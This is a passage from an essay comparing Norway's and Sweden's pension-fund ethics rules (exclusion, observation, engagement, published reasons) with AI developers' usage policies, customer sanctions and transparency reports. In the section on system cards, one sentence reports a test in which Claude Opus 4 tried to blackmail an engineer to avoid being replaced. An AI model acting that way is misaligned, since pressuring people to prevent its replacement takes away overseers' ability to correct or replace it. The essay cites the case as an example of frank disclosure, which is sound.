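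OpenAI's change was smaller. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. The new version dropped the military clause but still prohibited customers from using the service to develop weapons or harm people. The Intercept, a news site, reported the change two days later. OpenAI said it wanted to allow national security work such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency. By December, it was working with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones.

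OpenAI's old clause was arguably too broad, since it also covered work on army payrolls and hospitals. But it was easier to check, because anyone can tell whether a customer is an army. It takes inside knowledge to tell whether a model's summary of intelligence reports helped to kill somebody. OpenAI had replaced a rule like the coal threshold with one closer to Norway's test of contribution, but had no equivalent of Norway's council to apply it.

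The main developers' general policies now overlap a good deal. All prohibit sexual material involving children, help for terrorists and malicious hacking. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 also bans developing, procuring or using weapons, and requires OpenAI's approval for national security and intelligence work. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bans weapons development and many kinds of surveillance, but the company can agree different terms with selected government agencies. Google's policy of December 2024 allows exceptions where the company thinks substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

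Anthropic does have one rule with a numerical threshold. In September 2025 it barred companies from using its services if owners in countries where it doesn't offer them, chiefly China, hold more than 50 percent. Like the coal rule, this is easy to apply and probably easy to get around, for instance by cutting a stake to 49 percent.

### Who runs the list and what it costs them

The Ministry wrote Norway's list, so neither the Council nor the Bank could exempt a tobacco company, however well-run or profitable. Developers write their own lists, and the executives who would win a contract can usually also waive the restriction that would prevent it.

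Developers can detect breaches much more easily than the Council can, because they can scan the requests that customers send to their models. A developer loses much of this ability when a model runs on a government's classified network, and all of it when it publishes the model for anyone to download. No one outside the company routinely checks how many breaches it finds or ignores.

The biggest difference may be how much a refusal costs. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That was several percent of its sales, which were then running at about $5 billion a year. Norway's whole list costs its fund 0.03 percentage points of return a year. A customer that a developer turns away may well help pay for a competitor's next model, whereas no rival fund grows stronger because Norway has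 sold its tobacco shares. Developers' lists are therefore likely to come under more pressure than Norway's, and to be vaguest where the most money is at stake.

### "Someone else will do it"

Companies and investors often defend a doubtful contract or shareholding by saying that if they refuse, somebody else will step in. This doesn't weaken the case for refusing in order to avoid complicity, since a person who holds the door for a bank robber is at fault even if someone else would have held it. But it matters a great deal if the aim is to reduce harm, because the harm may happen anyway.

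Suppose that p is the chance that a replacement steps in, and s is how well the replacement serves the same purpose, from 0 for useless to 1 for just as good. The fraction of the harm that a refusal prevents is then

1 − p × s.

When Norway sells a share, p is 1 because every sale needs a buyer. For the company's daily business, s is also about 1, so the sale prevents nothing, which fits the event studies.

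For a developer, both figures can be lower. If there is an 80 percent chance that a rival takes the contract, and the rival's model is 70 percent as useful for the purpose, a refusal prevents 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44 percent of the harm. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, so if one refuses, the customer may have to use a weaker product, at least until the others catch up.

Maven is a discouraging example. Google left, and Palantir took over much of the work. Google's engineers might have developed the system faster, but the argument that another company would replace Google was broadly right.

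The argument that another supplier would do the job anyway is weaker when every supplier uses it. If three developers could each do a job, each can point to the other two, and all three may end up bidding for work that none of them wanted to start. Three or four developers could avoid this if each published a firm restriction and saw that the others had done the same. Investors can't, because a share has millions of possible buyers. An explicit agreement to refuse a customer might break competition law, but separate public lists would probably be safer. When one developer drops its list, as Google did, the damage is greater because the others lose a reason to keep theirs.

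Some developers make a stronger claim, that refusing would make matters worse because a less careful rival would get the work. This argument is not very convincing from a shareholder who never tries to influence the company. It is more convincing from a developer, which can insist that a person approves every strike or build in limits that a rival would leave out. But the developer also benefits from believing it, so it should have to name the likely rival and the safeguard the rival would omit. If it can't name either, revenue is the main thing it knows it would lose by refusing.

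## Observation and engagement instead of exclusion

A fund that sells its shares in a company can no longer vote at shareholder meetings, and a developer that drops a customer can no longer see what the customer does. In both cases, it may be better to stay involved and press for change.

Norway's guidelines offered two alternatives to exclusion. Under observation, Norges Bank kept the shares and put the company on a public list while the Council on Ethics followed its conduct, normally for four years. If the risk of serious wrongdoing stayed too high, the Bank could exclude the company. Under engagement, the Bank itself asks the company to change, in meetings or through its votes. In both cases, somebody has told the company what is wrong and is checking whether it improves, though from outside this can look like doing nothing because the fund still owns the shares and collects the dividends.

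Norges Bank ended 12 observations between 2015 and 2025. Two led to exclusion, and the other ten ended because the Council on Ethics no longer considered the risk unacceptable. That is a high success rate, but some of the ten companies, like Toronto-Dominion Bank, had probably begun to reform before their observation began.

Observation was less successful with Adani Ports, an Indian port operator. IPE reported that the Bank put the company on the watch list over a port project linked to Myanmar's military. Adani sold the project in 2023, but the Council could not learn enough about the buyer to rule out a continuing link, and the Bank excluded the company in 2024.

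### Norges Bank's tools as an owner

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) holds roughly 3,000 meetings with companies a year. It votes at more than 11,000 shareholder meetings, and since 2021 it has published its votes five days beforehand, with a reason whenever it opposes the board. It also publishes how it expects boards to handle subjects such as climate change, children's rights and tax, so companies can read its expectations without meeting the fund.

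NBIM can also sell shares on financial risk grounds without advice from the Council. Even the people who oversee this power are unclear about its limits. In its *Report for 2025*, Norges Bank's Supervisory Council (2026) asked why nobody had mentioned, during a review of the Bank's Israeli investments, that the Bank apparently had wider freedom to sell on risk grounds. The Bank answered that it had stayed within existing rules but conceded it could have communicated more clearly.

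Since November 2025, the Bank has had only these tools for new ethical cases. Grova argues that engagement loses force and credibility if the owner can't sell, and notes that a UN working group criticised Norway in March 2026 for removing divestment as a response to breaches of international norms. The Bank can still sell shares within its investment mandate. But exclusion has little lasting effect on share prices, so the threat of it probably works by embarrassing the company, which a quiet sale on risk grounds wouldn't do.

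### Sweden's council talks first

Sweden's AP funds set up a Council on Ethics in 2007, and it now belongs to AP2, AP3 and AP4. Unlike Norway's council, it is part of the investors' organisation and negotiates with companies. Twice a year it checks the funds' foreign holdings against international conventions that Sweden has signed. If it finds a violation, it asks the company to deal with the incident, compensate the people harmed and prevent a repeat.

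The AP Funds' Council on Ethics sets a loose time limit on talks. According to its *Annual Report 2021*, it may recommend exclusion if talks produce no reasonable outcome within four years. The council regards exclusion as a failure because the misconduct will probably continue unless another responsible investor buys the shares. AP2's *Sustainability Report 2025* (2026) also calls exclusion a last resort but doesn't specify a number of years.

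The table combines these two reports with AP2's *The Council on Ethics of the AP Funds sums up a year* and AP3's summary for 2024.

| Year | Dialogues over past incidents | Ended with goals met | Exclusions recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 85 (at year end) | 12 | 0 |
| 2023 | 76 | 7 | 3 |
| 2024 | 77 | 8 | 1 |
| 2025 | 60 (companies) | 7 | 0 |

From 2023 to 2025, about one in ten dialogues met its goals each year. If each dialogue is counted once for every year it was open, 26 of 213 ended, either because the goals were met or because the company was excluded. At that rate, the average dialogue would last about eight years. The true average is probably lower, since some dialogues presumably stop when the funds sell the shares for other reasons. Still, four years looks more like the point at which the council may lose patience than a deadline.

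### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it from inside "voice". *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two in a model. Each company causes harm worth *h* unless it spends *d* on becoming clean, so the world gains from a clean-up when *h* is greater than *d*. Shareholders put a weight λ on other people's welfare, where 0 means they are purely selfish and 1 means they value a stranger's dollar as much as their own. They own small pieces of many companies, the companies must follow the result of their votes, and each shareholder votes as if their own vote would decide the matter.

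A shareholder who owns a fraction *a* of the company votes for the clean-up if

λ × [h − (1 − a) × d] > a × d.

The left-hand side is the net gain to everyone else, multiplied by how much the shareholder cares about them, and the right-hand side is the shareholder's own loss. For someone with a tiny stake, that loss is close to zero, so even a faint concern for others is enough to outweigh it. If most shareholders have that much concern, the company cleans up exactly when it should.

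The paper's example is DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic chemical, PFOA, instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. Burning it would have cost $19 million and avoided harm worth $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20 percent of DuPont and would have borne $3.8 million of the cost, so it would have voted to burn the chemical only if λ was above 0.011. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have lost 19 cents. (The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family took part in DuPont's decision.)

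Exit does worse in the model because selfish investors buy the shares that responsible ones sell. Each seller also bears a private cost for a benefit that goes mostly to others. *Exit vs. Voice* (2020), an earlier summary by the same economists, concluded that at the levels of concern found in experiments, nobody would divest unless the pollution was extremely harmful.

Voice fails if most shareholders don't care at all, or if a large owner who would bear much of the cost controls the vote. A bidder may buy a company that has cleaned up and make it dirty again. The case for voice also assumes a binding vote, but most shareholder proposals at American companies are only advisory. Broccardo and colleagues concede that exit is better at changing people's minds, because every famous seller makes news while a vote makes news twice at most. This fits the evidence on Norway's exclusions, which seem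 to influence other investors more than they hurt the companies.

Norway's fund holds small stakes in thousands of companies, so it resembles the model's ideal voter. However, NBIM's engagement has to serve the fund's financial return. Most Norwegians would accept a slightly lower return to avoid abuses, which means their λ is above zero, but they have given their vote to a manager who must act as if λ were close to zero. NBIM can still press for a clean-up when it thinks the harm will eventually cost the fund money.

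### Dams, phosphate and cocoa

In 2015 a dam holding mining waste burst at Mariana in Brazil and killed 19 people. The Swedish council began discussing the danger with mining companies and other investors, but in 2019 another dam, owned by Vale, collapsed at Brumadinho and killed 270. Within a month the council had recommended that Vale be excluded, and AP1, then one of the funds, had begun selling SEK 407 million of the company's shares and bonds, as Fixsen and Reeve (2019) reported in *Swedish pension fund cuts Vale from portfolio*.

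The council also started a project with the Church of England Pensions Board to create a public database of dams, a global safety standard, and an institute to check that companies followed the standard. The two investors wrote to 726 companies. The database opened in January 2020 with information on nearly 2,000 dams, and the standard followed in August. The AP Funds' Council on Ethics counted all three goals as met in 2021, although the institute did not formally launch until January 2025.

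The database is about as concrete a result as engagement can produce. Anyone can open it, and a single shareholder could hardly have produced it by selling its shares. But the engagement was meant to stop dams from collapsing, and collapses are so rare that a few years without one would be little evidence that it worked.

Pollution is easier to measure. A 2021 study by Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, cited by Broccardo and colleagues, used data from individual plants and found that companies cut their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions after environmental activists targeted them with shareholder proposals. Such results may not hold today. *The Quiet and the Compliant* (2026) points out that most of the evidence for engagement predates the peak of the political backlash against responsible investment.

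Other engagements have failed. The Swedish council spent several years pressing companies over minerals from Western Sahara before it gave up and recommended exclusion. Blue and Green Tomorrow's *Swedish pension funds divest from firms over ethical concerns* quotes the council calling this "a setback".

The results in cocoa are harder to judge. The Swedish Council on Ethics started work on child labour in the industry in 2012. By its 2021 report, companies had better systems for finding and helping working children, but more than two million children in Ivory Coast and Ghana still did hazardous work in the cocoa supply chain. A year later, the AP funds were claiming "major improvements", according to IPE. In 2025 the council started a new project on the same problem. The earlier work may have helped many children, but after 13 years it is unclear what result would have convinced the council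 that its approach had failed.

### When engagement can't fail

Critics of engagement reasonably object that investors take credit when a company improves and say that change takes time when it doesn't. IPE reported that Peter Lundkvist of AP3, a former chair of the Swedish council, has acknowledged that the impact of this work can be hard to quantify.

Stated goals help, provided they concern the company's conduct rather than the investor's diligence. By the end of 2025, AP2 had identified 125 high-risk companies among the roughly 1,300 in its listed portfolios. It judged that seven managed their risks well and had opened talks with the other 118, so it declared its engagement goal met. It had also aimed for a portfolio that did not contribute to deforestation by 2025, and declared success because it had processes in place to work on this. AP2 did this work, but it could have met both goals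 while companies in its portfolio kept clearing forest.

AP2's method is better than its goals. The fund scores each company before talks begin and later scores it again on the same criteria, so it should be able to tell if a company has made no progress. The method would be even more convincing if the fund also scored similar companies it had not talked to, because some of them will improve without any help.

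It is harder to let talks drag on when the investor sets a deadline and says what it will do if the company misses it. An investor could tell a company at the outset that it has 18 months to compensate evicted farmers. If the company failed to do so, the investor would vote against the chair, and if nothing had changed a year later, it would sell its shares. A deadline may be too short for a difficult problem, but the investor can extend it, provided it has to explain why. The investor must also be willing to carry out its threats, or companies will learn to wait.

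### What a fund's voice is worth at an AI company

In August 2023 NBIM published its view of responsible AI. It wants boards to understand AI and take responsibility for it. It also wants companies to be open about how they use AI and to manage the risks to people, with human oversight. These requests are sensible, but they concern how a company makes decisions, so a developer could meet all of them and still sell a targeting system.

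NBIM has sometimes voted for more disclosure. In February 2024 it backed a proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI and publish its ethical guidelines. The proposal lost with about 37.5 percent of the vote, a high share for one the board opposed. In December 2025 NBIM supported a proposal for Microsoft to report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems, which also failed. In 2025 AP2 backed proposals on the unethical use of outside data to develop AI and on the human rights effects of AI-driven advertising, as well as one asking Amazon to be more open about the effects of AI.

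At Meta, such votes cannot win without the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, who holds about 61 percent of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, but a separate share held through the co-founders' company carries just over half the votes on most other questions. A losing vote can still show directors, journalists and employees how much support a proposal has among other shareholders. At Meta, those shareholders hold 39 percent of the votes, so a proposal that gets 25 percent of all votes has the support of 25/39, or 64 percent, of the votes that Zuckerberg doesn't control.

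Zuckerberg also owns about 13 percent of Meta's shares by value, which makes him hard to persuade. If a safeguard costs Meta $10 billion and prevents $30 billion of harm, he loses $1.3 billion, and in the model he agrees to it only if λ is above 0.06. A small, diversified shareholder would agree at almost any λ above zero.

Private talks don't depend on votes, but their record at these companies is weak. The Swedish council and the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote expectations for technology companies in 2020, and investors used them in talks with Meta, Alphabet and four others. By the end of 2021, several of the companies had hired more human rights staff and written clearer policies. Yet in early 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue. The talks may have prevented something worse, but people outside the meetings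 can't tell whether they did.

Even getting a proposal onto the ballot has become harder. The US Securities and Exchange Commission used to review companies' requests to leave proposals out, but it stopped for the 2026 season. *Responsible Investments Report 2025*, from the Nordic bank Nordea, reports that Amazon then told a group of investors it would omit their proposal on workers' freedom of association.

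Gulf and Asian state funds have a different kind of influence because they supply new capital when they join a private funding round. NBIM normally buys listed shares from other investors, so its money doesn't go to the company. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, and Abu Dhabi's MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority also took part. Both Gulf funds have invested in Elon Musk's xAI, and MGX has also invested in OpenAI.

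A developer that expects to need more money has reason to listen to such investors even if they have no votes. In a message to Anthropic's staff that Wired published in July 2025, Dario Amodei worried that the hope of future investment could give Gulf states soft power over the company. A fund with a strong ethics mandate could use that influence to ask for safeguards. But the Gulf states' funds answer to governments that may care more about getting data centres and advanced chips, and none has a public record of holding companies to ethical rules like that of Norway's fund.

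### Developers and their customers

An AI developer can engage with its customers much as a fund engages with companies, and it has stronger tools. It can make access conditional on who the customer is and what the customer plans to do. OpenAI, for example, introduced a scheme in February 2026 that gives vetted security specialists fuller use of its models' hacking abilities. The developer can then monitor use and respond to breaches in steps:

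1. a warning that names the breach and sets a date for fixing it
2. tighter limits, or the loss of the feature that the customer misused
3. suspension until the customer shows that it has fixed the problem
4. permanent loss of access

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described graduated sanctions like these in long-lived fisheries and irrigation systems. A small first penalty shows people that someone is watching without driving away those who made an honest mistake. This suits a business customer whose employee has broken a rule, but it would be reckless to start with a small penalty when someone is trying to make a biological weapon. In that case, the developer should go straight to the last step.

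In September 2025, Microsoft took a step short of exclusion. It disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit, but kept the Israeli military as a customer. Microsoft had investigated after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The sanction was quick and aimed at the abuse. However, Microsoft acted because journalists had found what its own checks had missed. An earlier review had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, and the company said it could not look at a customer's stored content.

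Whether to engage with a customer or refuse depends partly on how easily the customer can go elsewhere. Refusing prevents 1 − p × s of the harm, where p is the chance of a replacement and s is how well it does the job. Suppose that conditions and monitoring would prevent a fraction e. Engagement then prevents more harm if

e > 1 − p × s.

In the earlier example of a contract that a rival would probably take, engagement would have to prevent more than 44 percent of the harm. If the chance of a rival stepping in fell from 80 to 30 percent, it would have to prevent more than 79 percent. So engagement looks best when a rival is likely to step in, but that is also when a customer can most easily reject the conditions, which lowers e. The formula also leaves out the complicity of a developer that stays, which remains involved in any harm its conditions fail to stop.

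Powerful customers can also retaliate. When Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A developer is therefore in a much better position if it agrees on conditions, monitoring and penalties before the customer depends on the system or the developer depends on the customer's money.

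## Public reasons, disclosure rules and transparency ratings

Engagement mostly happens in private, so the public has to take an investor's word that it is pressing a company to change. Publishing more would help, but "transparency" can mean at least four things: disclosing what an institution holds, what it has decided, why, and the evidence in enough detail for an outsider to check. A fund might list every share it owns and never explain why it sold one. Reasons and evidence are rarer than lists because they take more work and can prove the institution wrong.

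### What Norway's fund published

Until November 2025, Norway's fund supplied all four, though outsiders could check only part of the evidence.

| | Until November 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings | Every company, with the size and value of the stake | No change |
| Votes | Five days ahead, with a reason for opposing the board | No change |
| Decisions | Every exclusion, observation and readmission | Readmissions and the end of observations |
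| Reasons and evidence | The Council on Ethics' full recommendation, and an explanation if Norges Bank chose another measure | Only for readmissions and the end of observations |
| Progress of engagement in ethical cases | Once a year | Not required by the ethical guidelines |

The fund did not name a company until it had sold the shares, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway wealth fund could exclude 4 companies over emissions*. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025) explains that other traders could otherwise exploit the news at the fund's expense. The fund's stake in Caterpillar was worth NOK 24.4 billion at the end of 2024, so a leak that lowered the price by 1 percent before the sale would have cost Norway NOK 244 million, or twelve times the Council's annual budget. For the recommendations that the Council published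 in 2025, the delay ranged from about eight weeks for Caterpillar to 29 weeks for the e-cigarette maker RLX Technology. Part of the delay was the time the Bank took to deliberate.

The interim rules of November 2025 ended the publication of new ethical cases. The Council on Ethics now sends the Bank confidential "risk assessments", and intends to apply the same threshold it used for recommending exclusion or observation. It had sent one by the end of 2025, but neither the company's name nor the Bank's response is public.

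The Bank must still keep the public list, which contained 180 excluded companies and 20 under observation at the end of 2025. But the Bank can only remove companies, not add them, so investors who rely on the list won't learn from it when another company commits serious misconduct.

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's interim rules also left out companies' right to comment on a draft, although the Council says it will keep contacting them. A confidential accusation harms a company less than a public one, but the company may find it harder to correct.

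NHH reports that the Gjedrem commission wants exclusions and the reasons for them to stay public. But the commission also wants the Bank to try engagement first in most cases. Unless the Bank publishes its reasons in those cases too, the public could learn less than it did before 2025, even if the old publication rule is restored.

### Reasons that a company can answer

In March 2025 the Council recommended excluding Eramet, a French mining company that operates a nickel mine on the Indonesian island of Halmahera. The mine's concession covers 450 square kilometres, mostly rainforest, and the operators had developed 27 square kilometres of it. The forest is home to the O'Hongana Manyawa, some of whom avoid all contact with outsiders and have no immunity to common diseases.

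Eramet denied that any uncontacted people lived in or near the concession, citing recent investigations that had found no sign of them. The Council on Ethics published this denial with its reply. It gave more weight to a 2010 environmental assessment that had found such groups there, and said later surveys had confirmed this. It added that the mine would affect these people even if they lived entirely outside the concession.

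Readers can dispute the Council's reasoning here. Someone who trusts the company's investigations more can say so, and an anthropologist can look up the 2010 assessment. If the Council had published only the name Eramet and the words "human rights and environment", the company would have had little specific to answer. Outsiders still can't check everything, because some cases rest on interviews with workers whom the Council has to keep anonymous. Readers have to trust the Council about those interviews.

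Published reasons also set precedents. The Council recommended excluding Bank Hapoalim, Bank Leumi and First International Bank of Israel on almost identical grounds. Each had given builders in Israeli settlements on the West Bank the guarantees that the law requires before homes can be built. Other banks can infer that issuing such guarantees puts them at risk of exclusion, but that merely having settlers as customers may not. Critics can also test the record for bias, as ADL's *An analysis of the Government Pension Fund Global's application of ethical exclusion* tries to do.

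Publication also made the Council more careful. In an August 2025 letter to the Ministry, the Council explained that because its recommendations became public, every fact in them had to be accurate and come from sources that others could verify. This slowed its work. The chair says the method is the same under the interim rules, which is believable because the people involved have worked this way for years. Their successors may be less careful if they never have to defend a finding in public.

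A company's own disclosures are a poor substitute. The Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri published extensive sustainability reports that did not mention the labour abuses at its yards, where subcontractors had underpaid thousands of workers, many of them migrants. The Council learned of the abuses from court cases. It also found that the company had taken legal action against journalists, union leaders and the labour inspectorate.

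### Who copies the list

At least one investor has to copy the list. Norway's smaller state fund, the Government Pension Fund Norway, invests mainly at home and held NOK 381 billion at the end of 2024. Its mandate bars it from owning any company excluded from the larger fund. This adds little pressure because the smaller fund has only about 2 percent of the larger fund's money.

Some evidence suggests that other investors copy Norway's exclusions. *Can Publicly Disclosed Ethical Exclusions Change Ownership Structures and Firm Behavior?* reports that other institutions exclude the companies on Norway's list seven times as often, on average. This alone doesn't prove copying, because a cigarette maker would be on many lists even if Norway had never published one. Most investors also don't publish their exclusions, as Berle and colleagues point out, which makes copying hard to detect.

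Changes in ownership after an announcement are better evidence. The same study found that, in the short term, sovereign wealth funds were the main investors to follow Norway in selling, while banks and trusts tended to buy. On average, the excluded companies' environmental and social ratings did not improve afterwards, but they did improve, at least for a while, when the announcement led many other investors to sell. This suggests Norway's influence depends on how many investors follow it, though investors may sell in large numbers only when a scandal is so bad that the company would have had to reform anyway.

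Published reasons probably make it easier for other investors to follow only some of Norway's exclusions. An investor that cares about rainforests but wants to stay out of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict can read the reasons for each exclusion, then drop Eramet and keep Bank Leumi. In their *Submission to Commission reviewing the Norwegian Government Pension Fund's Ethical Framework*, Oxfam, BankTrack and five other groups asked for fuller explanations because, they said, many investors use the decisions as a benchmark. These groups campaign for exclusions, so they have an interest in this being true, but the trade press has observed much the same.

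### The price of being visible

Publicity attracts retaliation as well as followers. The recommendation on Caterpillar accuses Israel's army of systematic violations of the laws of war, and a foreign government can quote that accusation against Norway. Norges Bank's governor, Ida Wolden Bache, said in February 2026 that expectations of responsible investment at home and abroad were diverging, according to Reuters' *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* (2026). The Norwegian Ministry of Finance warned in its 2026 white paper that other countries may react if they see the fund as a tool of Norwegian foreign policy.

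Withholding reasons isn't clearly safer, because the fund also publishes its holdings. People will eventually notice that a company is gone and, without reasons, will guess at the motive. By publishing its reasons, Norway can at least show that it applies the same test to suppliers of Myanmar's army as to suppliers of Israel's. This may persuade a fair-minded critic, but it will do little to stop a government that objects to the conclusion.

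### The Santiago Principles

Most sovereign wealth funds publish far less than Norway's, and the only international standard for them is voluntary. In 2007 and 2008, state funds from the Gulf and Asia bought large stakes in struggling Western banks, and politicians in the United States and Europe worried that the owners might have political motives. A group of countries with such funds responded by working with the International Monetary Fund to produce the voluntary standard, the Santiago Principles of October 2008.

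The 24 Santiago Principles cover a fund's legal basis, governance, investments and risk management. One of them asks funds to invest on economic and financial grounds, and to disclose any other considerations that affect their decisions. Norway's ethical exclusions comply because Norway announces them. A fund that made investments to please its president would also comply with this principle if it disclosed that reason.

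Members of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, which maintains the Santiago Principles, assess their own compliance and publish the results. They face no penalty for failing to comply. The principles were meant to reassure the countries where the funds invest, and they do little to help a citizen who suspects theft or a villager downstream of a mine.

### Ratings and the Angolan fund

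Outsiders also rate the funds, mostly from what the funds publish. Three of the best-known ratings work as follows:

- The Linaburg-Maduell index, run by the Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute, gives a point for each of ten disclosures. They include audited annual reports and the size of stakes, but also an office address and a website.
- The scoreboard that the economist Edwin Truman developed at the Peterson Institute scores 33 items on a fund's structure, governance, accountability and behaviour. In the 2019 edition, 64 funds averaged 66 out of 100, and Norway's got 100.
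- The research company Global SWF asks 25 yes-or-no questions each year about governance, sustainability and resilience. In 2025 Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, whose chairman is the crown prince, got full marks, up from 96 percent the year before.

A checklist like this is inexpensive to apply and easy for anyone to repeat. But it mostly measures whether a fund has policies and reports, which the fund can write in a few months without changing what it does with the money.

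Angola's sovereign wealth fund began in 2012 with $5 billion of oil money, and the president's son, José Filomeno dos Santos, soon became its chairman. By 2015 it scored 8 out of 10 on the Linaburg-Maduell index, which the Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute regards as adequate transparency. The fund had a website, published its accounts and named its outside manager, Quantum Global.

In 2017 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported, based on leaked documents called the Paradise Papers, that Quantum Global had earned more than $41 million in fees in 20 months and that the fund had invested in projects in which Quantum's founder, Jean-Claude Bastos, had his own interests, including a deepwater port. A new president removed dos Santos in January 2018. The authorities detained Bastos later that year and freed him in 2019, after a settlement in which Angola regained control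 of about $3 billion. Bastos denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

The high score was accurate in that the fund had published the items on the checklist, but the fund had not explained why it invested in its own manager's port. Requiring it to explain each large investment and disclose who else stood to gain would have been far more awkward for the fund than adding ten items to the checklist.

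### What AI developers publish

The system card is the nearest thing AI developers have to a fund's list of holdings. Developers publish it with a new model to describe the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The best cards are frank, such as the one from May 2025 in which Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional test, tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 percent of runs to avoid replacement by another model. But developers have also published cards late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card.

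Developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. A framework is closer to Norway's ethical guidelines than to the Council's recommendations, because it sets out criteria in advance rather than explaining the reasoning in a particular case.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the AI equivalent of the fund transparency ratings. It scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of the finished product.

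| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of all rated companies | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Scores rose in 2024 partly because developers gave the index's researchers information they had not made public before. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the set of companies changed and the researchers rewrote the indicators. The new indicators were more demanding, which explains some of the drop. In 2025 IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for lowest, with 14.

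The index has the same weakness as the fund ratings. A developer gets the point for disclosing what it does, whether or not it does it well, so IBM's 95 doesn't mean its models are the safest. The index would also reveal little about a targeting contract that the developer never mentioned.

### The new disclosure laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of this practice into law. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for companies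 this size, but the law does make false statements about catastrophic risk illegal.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on confidential reporting. Signing is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only where these help assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

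The AI Office can request information that a newspaper could not get, so the European approach may produce better evidence. But it resembles Norway's interim rules, under which a qualified official sees the assessment and the public has to trust that somebody acted on it. California's approach lets outsiders compare a developer's conduct with its published framework, though they usually have only the developer's own evidence.

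Both are about the dangers of models, and neither makes a developer explain whom it agrees to serve.

### The missing decisions on hard cases

Norway's Council published a reasoned decision on a difficult case, along with the other side's reply. No AI developer regularly does the same. The cases developers do publish are mostly easy ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, report on hackers, fraudsters and propagandists whose accounts they have closed. These reports are useful to security experts, but they cover conduct that is plainly wrong, such as extortion, and don't include a reply from the account holder.

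A police force may ask to use a developer's AI to search footage of a demonstration, or an army may ask to use it to rank targets. The developer must decide many difficult requests like these under its use restrictions, but outsiders see only the restrictions. They can't tell whether the developer treats two police forces alike, or whether it made an exception for a large customer.

Anthropic's public explanation, in February 2026, of why it would not accept the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons may be the closest any developer has come to giving public reasons of this kind. The Pentagon also gave its side, so people could compare the two. But Anthropic gave its explanation during a dispute that was already public. If the two sides had agreed privately, the public would probably have heard neither argument.

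### Security, trade secrets and privacy

Developers have some good reasons for saying less than the Council did. A detailed report on how a model helped someone work on a pathogen could teach others to do the same. Governments classify much of their military work, and a developer may not be free to confirm that a contract exists. Customers have a right to keep their business private, and many would avoid a supplier that published opinions about them. The Council never had this problem because it didn't sell anything to the companies it judged. A developer's published reasons could also serve in court as evidence that it knew about a risk.

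These reasons don't all apply to the same information. Trade secrets may justify a company's silence about how it trained a model, but the company can explain why it turned down a police force without revealing its training methods. Privacy is a strong reason to withhold information about individuals, but a weaker one for governments and large companies. Meta's Oversight Board has for years published full decisions about people's posts without naming most of those people. Disclosure can teach attackers, but mainly through technical details, which a developer can usually leave out when explaining why it stopped a release.

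Classified work is the hardest to deal with and includes some of the gravest cases. For this work, a developer may only be able to explain its reasons to an outsider with security clearance and publish the number of cases. That is much less than the Council offered, because the public cannot tell from the number of cases whether the decisions were right.

Norway's delay would help with the rest. A developer that published its reasons six months after a decision would reveal less to competitors and could let a customer see the draft first. SB 53 also sensibly lets a developer black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets or security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Outsiders then at least know that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether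 the stated reason was honest.

A developer also wouldn't have to publish much. In 2025 the Council worked on cases involving 363 companies and published recommendations on 15, or about 4 percent. It had to publish whenever the Bank made a decision, so it couldn't choose the cases that made it look good. A developer free to choose which 15 cases to publish would presumably pick refusals it was proud of and leave out a contract that half its staff had opposed.

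## Norway's suspension of its ethics rules and the pressure behind it

Norway suspended its sovereign wealth fund's ethics rules ten weeks after the fund announced it had excluded Caterpillar. The dispute had begun earlier that summer with a much smaller company.

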